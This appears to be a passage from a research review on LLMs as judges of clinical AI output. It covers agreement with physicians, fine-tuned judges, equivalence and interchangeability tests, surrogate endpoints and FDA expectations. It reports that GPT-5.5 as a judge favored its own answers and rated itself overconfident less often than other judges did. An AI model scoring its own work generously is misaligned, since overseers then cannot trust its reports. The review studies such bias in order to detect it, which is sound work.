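Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, looked at the ranking of whole systems. Their question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, during one week in June 2026. OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 answered the questions. Then 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty, compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them, and chose the better one separately on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose LLMs also judged the same pairs.

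The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five dimensions. The LLM judges also mostly ranked OpenEvidence first, but ordered the other systems quite differently.

| Judge | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| LLM jury | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

The last column follows from the taus if there were no ties, because four systems make six pairs on each of the five dimensions. If a judge and the physicians both put OpenEvidence first on a dimension, the three pairs that include it match, so tau is at least 0. GPT-5.5 and the jury have negative taus, so each must have put another system first on at least one dimension. GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility.

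These taus cover only four systems, so reversing one pair changes a dimension's tau by 0.33, and some pairs were nearly tied. On accuracy, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost was −1.5% for Claude and −2.1% for Gemini, so a judge that reversed those two barely disagreed with the physicians. Individual physicians did not agree closely with one another either, with kappas from 0.09 for verifiability to 0.38. But as a group they clearly liked GPT-5.5's answers least on every dimension, so a judge that ranked it higher contradicted a well-established preference.

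GPT-5.5 favored its own answers even when scores were averaged over hundreds of questions. A jury did not solve the problem either, since its tau was lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone.

OpenEvidence recruited and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of those it emailed finished the survey. None of the paper's authors work for the company, and the statistician analyzed the data without knowing which system was which. The company's role is a reason to be cautious about OpenEvidence's lead, but it matters less for the comparison of judges, because the LLMs and the physicians saw the same answers. The LLM judges had no written rubric or reference answer and ran with minimal reasoning, so they might have agreed better with the physicians in a more careful setup.

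Other studies disagree about how often LLM judges favor their own answers. In MedQADE, five of the judges had also written answers, and four of them scored their own 8 to 16 percentage points more generously than judges from other model families did. Most also favored answers from other models in their family. Bassett and colleagues found no such preference in their jury. A developer who uses one LLM family to both write and score notes would have to check for this preference in those notes.

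### One rubric and different scores

Judges can give different scores even when they use the same rubric. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,217 physician scores from seven studies into a benchmark called GRAND-ROUNDS. LLM judges then scored the same responses with the same rubrics as the physicians. The table shows average scores on two of the tasks, as percentages of the maximum.

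| Scorer | Landmark diagnostic cases | *NEJM* case conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 74% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 59% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57% | 71% |

The landmark cases have a 19-point rubric that gives credit for the final diagnosis, the next steps, and the evidence for and against each diagnosis. On these cases, Gemini and Claude differed by 17 points on average. The *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences use a scale from 0 to 5 for how close a list of possible diagnoses comes to the right one.

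No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences but the most lenient on real emergency-department cases, where its scores averaged 82% and the physicians' averaged 78%. A team that measured Claude's strictness on the conferences and added the difference to its emergency scores would have moved them further from the physicians' scores, so any correction has to be based on physician scores for the same task.

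*Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar offset with a detailed checklist. Gemini wrote reports on MRI scans, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each one against the radiologist's report on 14 items, such as tumor size and spread to nearby tissue. Two senior radiologists scored 18 of the same pairs of reports with the same rubric. The radiologists' intraclass correlation with each other was 0.743, but Claude's with their consensus was 0.283. This form of the correlation falls when raters' average scores differ, and Claude was much stricter, averaging 65% to the radiologists' 81%. With 18 cases, both correlations have wide confidence intervals. Missing clinical information cannot explain the gap, though, because the two reports contained everything needed for scoring.

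### What fine-tuning repaired

Buckley and colleagues also tried to make a judge's scores agree with physicians' by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on physician scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. They called the result PrecepTron. The table gives the share of scores that were close to the physicians', with weighted kappa in parentheses. "Close" means within one point on the 0-to-5 scale used for the case conferences and emergency cases, and within 10% on the other tasks.

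| Task | Before fine-tuning | PrecepTron | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* case conferences | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

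The gain on the landmark cases required only 93 scored responses from two cases. Neither adding scored examples to the prompt nor optimizing the prompt automatically helped consistently. With the examples, agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron reached the physicians' level of close agreement on three tasks but fell well short of that level on the management cases.

On the emergency cases, close agreement rose while kappa fell. This can happen because a one-point tolerance is generous on that scale. A judge that gave every response a 4 would be close to every physician score of 3, 4 or 5, but its kappa would be 0. Buckley and colleagues did not find this problem in PrecepTron, whose training data repeated the rarer low and middle scores to prevent it. Without this repetition, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, while close agreement changed little.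 A hospital that checked only close agreement might not notice that its judge no longer identified poor notes.

On cases outside its training data, PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, such as how LLMs compared with physicians. This is good evidence that a calibrated judge can recover differences between groups. But PrecepTron learns the preferences of the physicians who supplied the scores, so it reproduces their scoring standard without testing whether it is right.

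Fine-tuning a scorer does not fix the rubric it uses. The scorer can apply a physician-written rubric much as physicians would and still give a high score to a response that misses the disease. Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first 20 or so words of a landmark case about a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, but the woman had pernicious anemia. PrecepTron still gave the response at least 80% of the points because the rubric rewards the quality of the reasoning as well as the diagnosis.

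### Replacing a clinical panel in German hospital texts

Pakull and colleagues asked what would change if a hospital replaced its expert panel with an LLM judge. They used four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen, each of which clinicians had already assessed in one of three formats. They tested six open-weight LLMs with several kinds of prompt. A hospital can run such models on its own computers, which matters in Europe because privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies, though stronger proprietary models might do better. For each format, the researchers chose one of the judges that agreed best with the clinicians and compared its verdicts with the panel's.

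| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Summaries of clinical reports and nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed category | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choice between two texts | Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by an LLM | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Error detection | Letters explaining tumor-board results to patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed | 5–18% |

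The 57.2% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because a single clinician would also differ from the panel on many ratings. The paper does not give the equivalent figure for a single clinician, but it treats an average distance from the panel's median of 0.53 points for report summaries and 0.82 for nursing summaries as human-level. Most LLM judges did about as well as this on nursing summaries, but all of them did significantly worse on report summaries.

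The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Clinicians who disagree for ordinary reasons should rate sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, usually erred in the same direction on a given criterion. It overrated the succinctness of the report summaries by 1.31 points on average and rated nearly every summary too high. The table shows its average error on five other criteria.

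| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |

A hospital that used this judge would rate its summaries as more accurate and concise, but less thorough, than its clinicians would. If it then revised the system to raise the thoroughness score, the summaries would probably get longer, although the clinicians already found them less concise than the judge did.

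A high agreement coefficient can coexist with errors of this size. Pakull and colleagues measured agreement on the ratings with a coefficient that uses quadratic weights, so on a five-point scale

credit for a pair of ratings = 1 − (difference / 4)².

A rating that is one category off still gets 94% of full credit, and a rating two categories off gets 75%. A judge that rated every summary one point too high would therefore have 94% agreement before the correction for chance. Averaged over the criteria, the judges' coefficients ranged from 0.62 to 0.87, and Pakull and colleagues say they mostly reproduced the favorable reliability results from earlier English studies. The disagreement became obvious only when they looked at the direction of the errors and the decisions that would change.

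The clinicians and the LLM judge both ranked discharge summaries written by clinicians above the LLM's overall, but they gave different verdicts in about two of every five individual comparisons. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the LLM's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. The judge preferred the human-written one in 66.3% and the LLM's in 33.7%, a much smaller gap. Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed between 17% and 34% of the votes, depending on the judge, and most of these changes favored the LLM's text.

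The best of the six models missed 10% of errors. Others did much worse, and the weakest missed 87% of the major and critical errors. The best model did so well partly by flagging many sections that the oncologists considered sound, so it had the lowest overall agreement with them. The standard was also demanding, because an error counted if either of two oncologists had marked it. An oncologist working alone would also miss any error that only the other one noticed, and the paper does not report how often that happened. The 10% figure is therefore a reason to keep a clinician in the process, but it does not show that one clinician would miss fewer errors.

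When Pakull and colleagues gave the LLM judges definitions from the codebook that had trained the human raters, every model's average error in rating summaries rose. Worked examples improved most models' ratings but lowered one model's detection of errors by 15 percentage points. In the earlier work on omissions in clinical notes, a detailed rubric made LLM graders agree better with one another, but that does not mean they will agree better with clinicians.

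Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges differed most from the clinicians where the clinicians were unanimous. Much of this may come from their measure, which counts any departure from a unanimous rating as a large divergence but allows for several different ratings when the clinicians are split. On plain average error, the judges came slightly closer to the clinicians as the clinicians' agreement increased.

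Pakull and colleagues concede that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of a model consistently, as long as the evaluation stays the same and the developer reports the bias with the score. This is reasonable, but they cannot test it with their data because each set of texts came from only one LLM. The bias would also have to affect each version equally, and a judge that gives nearly every summary the top rating for succinctness cannot rank the versions on succinctness.

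### Declining to judge, and answers that should have been cautious

The physicians in the MedQADE study could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise. Their median rate of declining rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, marked all 19,000 answers. Kappa does not reflect this difference, because Philipp and colleagues excluded from its calculation any answer that the rater had declined to mark.

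A physician who declines to judge a case can pass it to a specialist. An LLM judge that always gives a verdict does not indicate which cases need a second opinion, so someone else has to decide which verdicts to check. Abstaining more often would help only if the judge abstained on the answers it was likely to misjudge, which Philipp and colleagues did not test.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* examined caution in LLM answers. The author deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had four LLMs respond. A good response would acknowledge the missing information or ask for it. Four LLM judges and two independent clinicians then decided whether each of 50 sampled responses was appropriately cautious.

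| Rater | Responses rated appropriately cautious |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four LLM judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The safest conclusion is that the LLM judges resembled a lenient clinician. GPT-5.5 passed 17 responses that the stricter clinician failed, and failed only one that the stricter clinician passed. Requiring all four judges to approve a response reduced those 17 passes to 8.

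The automatic deletion often cut a message in the middle of a word, and the author judged that 14 of the 33 different prompts were still answerable afterward. But the gap between the judges and the human majority was wider on the clinical questions that did lack necessary information.

Removing any one of the four judges did not change the panel's ranking of the four systems. But when GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated its own responses as overconfident 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the other three judges, and moved itself from third place to second. Although the panel's ranking was stable, its verdicts were more lenient than the stricter clinician's.

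### The results by type of agreement

The table shows the main results on order, scores and decisions. A blank means that the study did not report agreement with clinicians at that level, or that its published figures cannot be used for a comparison.

| Study | Order | Scores | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | | Agreement 0.818; median difference 0 | |
| Collaco and colleagues | | | 93.1% same category; 35 of 357 faulty answers passed |
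| Bassett and colleagues | Spearman 0.52–0.68; second panel 0.11–0.40 | Jury about 1 point stricter on a 1–5 scale | |
| Feng and colleagues | Tau −0.20 to 0.47; jury −0.07 | | |
| Buckley and colleagues | PrecepTron reproduced the main comparisons in five studies | Frontier judges up to 17 points apart | |
| Gu and colleagues | | Correlation 0.283; between radiologists 0.743 | |
| Pakull and colleagues | 41.7% of pairwise winners changed | 57.2% of ratings changed | About 10% of serious errors missed |
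| Philipp and colleagues | | | Kappa 0.694; physicians 0.709 |
| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | | | 66–84% passed; clinicians 52% and 70% |

Only Pakull and colleagues have an entry in every column, but they used different texts for each format. No study in the table measured all three levels on the same outputs, so none can show how often a judge that ranks a set of notes well also makes the right decision about each one.

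Part of the variation comes from how much the judge has to decide for itself. A judge that only has to check whether a short answer means the same as a reference answer has little room for its own preferences. The perioperative judge had approved guidance and explicit rules for borderline cases. In Real-POCQi, the judges had no reference and had to decide which of two long answers was more useful to a physician. The cancer reports show that a reference does not fix the scoring scale. LLMs and physicians still have to decide how much credit a partly correct item deserves, and they may decide differently even when they agree about what is wrong.

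The range of quality also matters, as it did for search systems. In MedQADE, the five LLMs that supplied answers were between 18% and 66% accurate, which left many plainly wrong answers to find. Feng and colleagues compared four strong systems, and physicians rated two of them almost equally accurate.

Some criteria also depend on a standard that is not in the text. A reader can check a summary's dose against the record, but whether the summary is succinct depends on how much a busy doctor on that ward wants to read. An LLM trained on general writing may have learned a different standard. A judge can even make opposite errors on the same criterion. The German judge overrated usefulness in report summaries and underrated it in nursing summaries. A team therefore cannot measure a judge's bias on one kind of document and apply the correction to another.

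A rubric for clinical notes might ask whether the new lisinopril dose is 20 mg, which an LLM judge can probably check well, and whether the note leaves out anything important, which is harder to check. An overall agreement figure combines both kinds of criterion. The Hyperscribe rubrics have two compulsory criteria, on completeness and on not repeating the chart. These resemble thoroughness and succinctness, on which the judge in the German study made some of its largest errors. If the Hyperscribe scorer has similar biases, they could raise the agreement between the clinicians' rubrics and o3's, because the same scorer applies both.

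## What a claim of clinical equivalence would have to show

Clinics often need to know whether a new, cheaper instrument can replace the one they already use, even though neither gives the true value. Many medical studies used to answer this with a correlation coefficient, and Bland and Altman (1986) explained why that is a mistake in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. Two sets of readings correlate perfectly if they fall on any rising straight line, but one instrument can replace the other only if the readings are nearly equal. For example, skinfold calipers measure a double thickness of fat. If one clinic records the reading and another records half of it, their figures correlate perfectly but can't be used interchangeably, because one is twice the other.

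In Bland and Altman's main example, 17 people blew into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings correlated at 0.94 and differed by only 2.1 liters per minute on average. But for an individual, the meters could differ by almost 80 liters per minute in either direction, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use.

### Limits of agreement for rubric scores

Bland and Altman call this range the limits of agreement:

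limits = mean difference ± 2 × standard deviation of the differences.

About 95% of differences should fall inside the limits if they are roughly normally distributed. The same calculation works for rubrics. These six notes have the same order under both rubrics:

| Note | Clinician's rubric | LLM's rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| B | 78 | 90 | 12 |
| C | 70 | 86 | 16 |
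| D | 62 | 80 | 18 |
| E | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| F | 40 | 56 | 16 |

Tau is 1, but the LLM's rubric scores the notes 15 points higher on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.3, so the limits of agreement are 15 ± 6.6, or about 8 to 22 points. Subtracting 15 from the LLM's scores would still leave differences of up to about 7 points either way. The breathing meters, by contrast, had almost no average difference but a wide scatter. A study therefore has to report both the average difference and the limits. It also needs far more than six notes, because with six, each limit is uncertain by about 6 points.

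Some of the scatter comes from the LLM scorer. Repeat scores in the Hyperscribe study mostly varied by up to about 8 points, so even two rubrics with identical criteria would have limits of roughly ±8 points if the LLM scored each note once under each. Averaging several runs would narrow the limits, but a developer who validated an average of five runs would have to keep averaging five.

Bland and Altman say researchers should ideally decide in advance how much difference is tolerable, which is a clinical judgment. A difference of 10 liters per minute between the meters would not affect treatment, but a difference of 100 probably would. Rubric points are harder to interpret because the same number of points can stand for different faults. In the lisinopril rubric at the start of this report, the correct dose is worth 50 points out of 100. If an LLM's rubric gave full credit for a wrong dose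 in one note out of 12 and matched the clinician's rubric everywhere else, the average difference would be about 4 points.

### Showing that a difference is small enough

A study that finds no significant difference between two rubrics has not shown that they agree. Suppose ten notes score 10 points higher on average under the LLM's rubric, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about −4 to 24 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a mean difference of 24 points. This result is more likely in smaller studies.

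An equivalence test takes a meaningful difference, rather than no difference, as its null hypothesis. Researchers first choose a margin on clinical grounds, say 5 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the LLM's rubric scores at least 5 points too high on average, and one of the hypothesis that it scores at least 5 points too low. They can claim equivalence only if they reject both. With each test at the usual 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the mean difference must lie between −5 and 5.

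Two methods can show a statistically significant difference and still be equivalent. Bland and Altman give the example of two devices for measuring oxygen in the blood, whose readings differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval (0.13 to 0.70) that excludes zero. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 to 2.8, and Bland and Altman were confident that the new device could replace the old one.

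For a paired comparison in which the true difference is zero, the number of notes needed is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × (standard deviation / margin)².

The first 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the second from wanting a 90% chance of passing both tests. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a margin of 5, this gives 10.8 × 16, or about 174 paired notes. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the number to 693. If the LLM's rubric is 2 points too lenient, a 5-point margin requires about 381 notes, because the true difference is only 3 points from the limit. The formula assumes that the notes are independent, so a set like Hyperscribe's, in which many cases share a patient, would need more.

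A non-inferiority test checks for a difference only in the harmful direction. A hospital concerned mainly about wrong passes would test only whether the LLM's rubric is too lenient, which would need about 138 notes under the original assumptions.

Both tests concern averages. In the 174-note example, the limits of agreement for an individual note are still ±40 points, because the standard deviation is 20. A rubric that passed could replace the clinician's rubric for estimating a system's average score, but a hospital could not rely on it to decide whether to release a particular note.

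Medical imaging studies have chosen their margins in several ways. *Validation of a novel 3D-printed anthropomorphic pediatric abdomen phantom using photon-counting CT* set a margin of 6 units of CT brightness, given that doctors use differences of 10 units or more to identify certain lesions. *MRI‐based synthetic CT shows equivalence to conventional CT* based its margins for hip measurements on how much human observers' measurements vary. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compared two X-ray views of children's hips, used a margin of 3 degrees that the researchers agreed on among themselves.

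The first approach suits rubrics best, although someone has to work out which score differences would change a decision. A margin based on how much clinicians differ is easier to obtain, but it widens as clinicians disagree more.

### Serious errors need a separate test

Serious errors are too rare to have much effect on an average, so a claim of equivalence also needs a direct estimate of how often the LLM's rubric misses them. Suppose researchers collect 150 notes with known serious errors, and the LLM's rubric leads to a failing verdict on all of them. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 2%, the chance of no misses in 150 notes would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 2%, and in general

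upper bound ≈ 3 / number of errors tested, when there are no misses.

Lowering the upper bound on the miss rate to 1% would take about 300 errors with none missed, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. A single miss among the 150 would raise the bound to about 3.1%. The bound applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. If the 150 notes contain 30 errors of each of five kinds, such as wrong doses and missing allergies, the bound for any one kind is about 10%. The researchers would also have to report false alarms, since a rubric that failed every note would never miss an error.

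*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how hard it would be to find enough errors. Two doctors checked each sentence of 450 notes that GPT-4 had mostly drafted from primary-care consultations, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found unsupported statements in 191 sentences, or 1.47% of the total. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were about 0.42 faulty sentences per note. The doctors classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

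Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%, but that is a share of transcript sentences, so it is not directly comparable with the rate of unsupported statements. They counted 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major unsupported statements. A test set made only of invented facts would therefore leave out omissions, the more common kind of serious error.

The totals combine 18 experiments on the same 25 consultations, and some versions of the software were much worse than others. One experiment produced 25 of the 84 major unsupported statements. A later one produced two in 25 notes, and no major omissions. At that rate, doctors would have to check every sentence of about 1,900 notes to find 150 serious errors. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the rate for current systems may be quite different.

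Editing errors into good notes would take much less work than finding real ones, but an invented error may be easier to spot. A reasonable test would include both planted errors and every real error the team can find, with separate results for each group. It would also have to cover the scoring as well as the rubric, because a rubric with the right criterion is little use if the scorer fails to apply it. For example, the best LLM judge in the German hospital study missed about a tenth of serious errors.

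### Replacing one member of a panel

Radiologists often compare two kinds of scan without knowing the correct diagnosis. A test of interchangeability gets around this by asking how much disagreement would increase if one reader switched to the new scan. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses it to compare a standard set of spine scans with a simplified one:

individual equivalence index = agreement when both readers use the standard scans − agreement when one reader uses the simplified scans.

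The researchers then resampled patients to get a confidence interval. For rubrics, suppose two clinicians' rubrics lead to the same release decision on 84% of notes, and a clinician's and an LLM's do so on 80%. The index is the difference, 4 percentage points. If its upper confidence limit is 7 points and the margin is 5, the study has not shown that LLM and clinician rubrics are interchangeable.

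The index can detect a problem even when the agreement rate is high. In *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014), a semiautomated method of sizing heart valves agreed with manual measurement 87.6% of the time, but replacing an expert's manual measurement with it would have increased the frequency of disagreement by between 1.7% and 12.2%.

The index treats existing disagreement between readers as acceptable. If two clinicians make the same release decision only 60% of the time, an LLM's rubric that matches 58% of a clinician's decisions might pass, although neither figure is good enough for releasing notes. *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) requires disagreements to be similar in type as well as frequency. If clinicians disagree with each other mostly about brevity but with the LLM's rubric mostly about doses, the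 rubrics are not interchangeable even if the index is zero.

Omoumi and Obuchowski also require interchangeability for every type of information that the old method provides. If doctors use the standard scan to check both worn spinal discs and bone marrow, a new scan must work for both to replace it. For rubrics, this means testing medication accuracy, omissions and other important dimensions separately. Shah and colleagues could use their existing Hyperscribe rubrics to calculate the index for any pass mark.

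*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a similar test for LLM judges and recommends using at least three human raters. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or that person is closer to the remaining raters. The LLM passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters.

"Well enough" includes an allowance for the LLM's lower cost, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 0.2 when the raters are experts. Suppose that on 200 notes the LLM is closer to the other clinicians on 20, the clinician who was left out is closer on 40, and they tie on the other 140. The LLM is then at least as close on 80% of notes and the clinician on 90%. The gap of 0.10 is significantly below 0.2, so the LLM beats this clinician under the test, even though the clinician was closer on twice as many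 notes.

The allowance makes sense for a researcher who has to label thousands of texts on a fixed budget. It is a poor clinical margin because it is largest where human judgment is most expensive. Calderon and colleagues say researchers can choose another value and should consider the consequences of mistakes, so a clinical team could set a much smaller allowance.

High agreement can also hide rare errors. Human experts gave the top score 89% of the time when rating whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The only LLM to pass Calderon and colleagues' test on this measure also gave the top score very often, although its scores correlated poorly with the experts' overall. Similarly, a judge that approved nearly every clinical note could agree with clinicians on most notes and miss the few with important errors. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items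 with rarer labels. Their test can also use ranks instead of scores, but a pass would then again be evidence only about order.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace one of three human labels on each item with the LLM's and test whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set amount. Their default allows disagreement to rise by 10%, so human agreement of 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha may fall to 0.56, and agreement of 0.20 may fall to 0.12. The LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations of an LLM and a dataset. Results on the one dataset with known correct labels, a set of small photographs, support the test. Eight of the nine LLM setups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

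All these methods use the humans' shared judgments as the standard, so an LLM that flags a drug interaction the clinicians overlooked will score worse for it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the LLM limits any test based on human labels. A set of notes with known errors avoids this problem because the correct verdict does not depend on agreement among raters.

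### From ratings to patients

An LLM's rubric could pass all these tests without anyone knowing whether patients do better when notes score higher. Drug trials have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that researchers use because outcomes such as survival take longer to observe. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict condition for them: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Roughly, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so a correlation between surrogate and outcome is not enough.

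*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) collects cases in which surrogates failed. The best known involves encainide and flecainide, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats predict death, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In a large trial, patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

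For clinical notes, the treatment is a change to the software and the surrogate is the rubric score. If a developer raises the completeness score by making notes longer, busy doctors may skim them and miss a dose change. The score would not reflect this harm because the rubric does not measure how people read the notes. An error in a note can also lower the score without affecting the patient if a doctor corrects it before signing. A score from a clinician's rubric is also a surrogate, so an equivalent LLM rubric has the same weakness.

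Evidence connecting rubric scores to patient outcomes is hard to find. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) warns that an overfitted system can score well on a benchmark without being effective in practice. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed risks to patient safety. In a hospital pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries that TechTarget describes, physicians' burnout decreased but the time they spent did not, and the summaries had high omission rates. No single score for the text would have predicted all of these results.

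Clinicians' corrections are a more practical outcome to study. A hospital could record what doctors change before they sign each note, then check whether the notes that needed important corrections scored low on the LLM's rubric. Shah and colleagues did not link their user comments to rubric scores. Doctors overlook some errors and change some wording only for style, so corrections are an imperfect measure, but they come from the doctor responsible for the patient and can reveal faults that neither rubric includes.

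### What regulators accept from LLM judges

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet set a standard for evidence from LLM judges. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and took comments until October 19. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect in applications.

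Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) summarizes the FDA's proposals, under which developers would fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Their rubrics would follow clinical guidelines or be validated by experts, and the people judging the outputs would be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA writes in the discussion paper that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". It is therefore considering LLM judges, but under conditions that many current evaluations would fail. For example, an OpenAI model that scored notes from a system built on another OpenAI model would not seem independent of the underlying model's developer.

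Benchmark scores would not be enough either. The FDA suggests following them with clinical confirmation. Options include testing the software on past patients' data, running it without showing doctors its output, and conducting a prospective study. Open-ended outputs could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician, and the agency asks how large such studies should be.

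Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, has argued for LLM judges since 2024. It also says that a developer must validate an LLM judge against a sample of human verdicts. This advice is sensible but may be Innolitics's own reading of the paper. A tool that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, in which case a hospital or software company would have to set its own standard.

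### Equivalence and routine testing

Developers can fairly object that this is too much to ask of a routine check. Shah and colleagues propose LLM-written rubrics mainly for testing whether a new version of a system writes worse notes. For that purpose, an LLM's rubric does not have to give the same scores as a clinician's. If it scores every version 15 points too high, the error cancels out when the developer subtracts one version's score from another's.

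The developer needs to know whether the LLM's score falls when quality falls. One way to test this is to restore old faults, such as a prompt that dropped the allergy list, and count how many of these worse versions score lower under the LLM's rubrics. The developer could repeat the test occasionally instead of before every release. Even a full equivalence study of average scores would be affordable as a one-off. At the Hyperscribe study's price of $29.50 per rubric, clinician rubrics for 174 notes would cost about $5,100.

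A routine check of average scores would still miss rare, serious faults. If an update puts a wrong dose in one note out of 100, and the dose is worth 50 points, the average score falls by half a point. Even with 823 cases, ordinary variation between versions could easily hide a change that small. A developer would have to count failures on safety criteria separately and check that the rubrics contain those criteria.

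The evidence a team needs also depends on how it uses the result. If clinicians read a sample of notes from every new version before release, the LLM's rubrics are one safeguard among several, and evidence that they detect most declines in note quality may be enough. If the team releases a new version to every clinic on the basis of a passing score alone, it also needs to know how often the rubrics miss a dangerous note.
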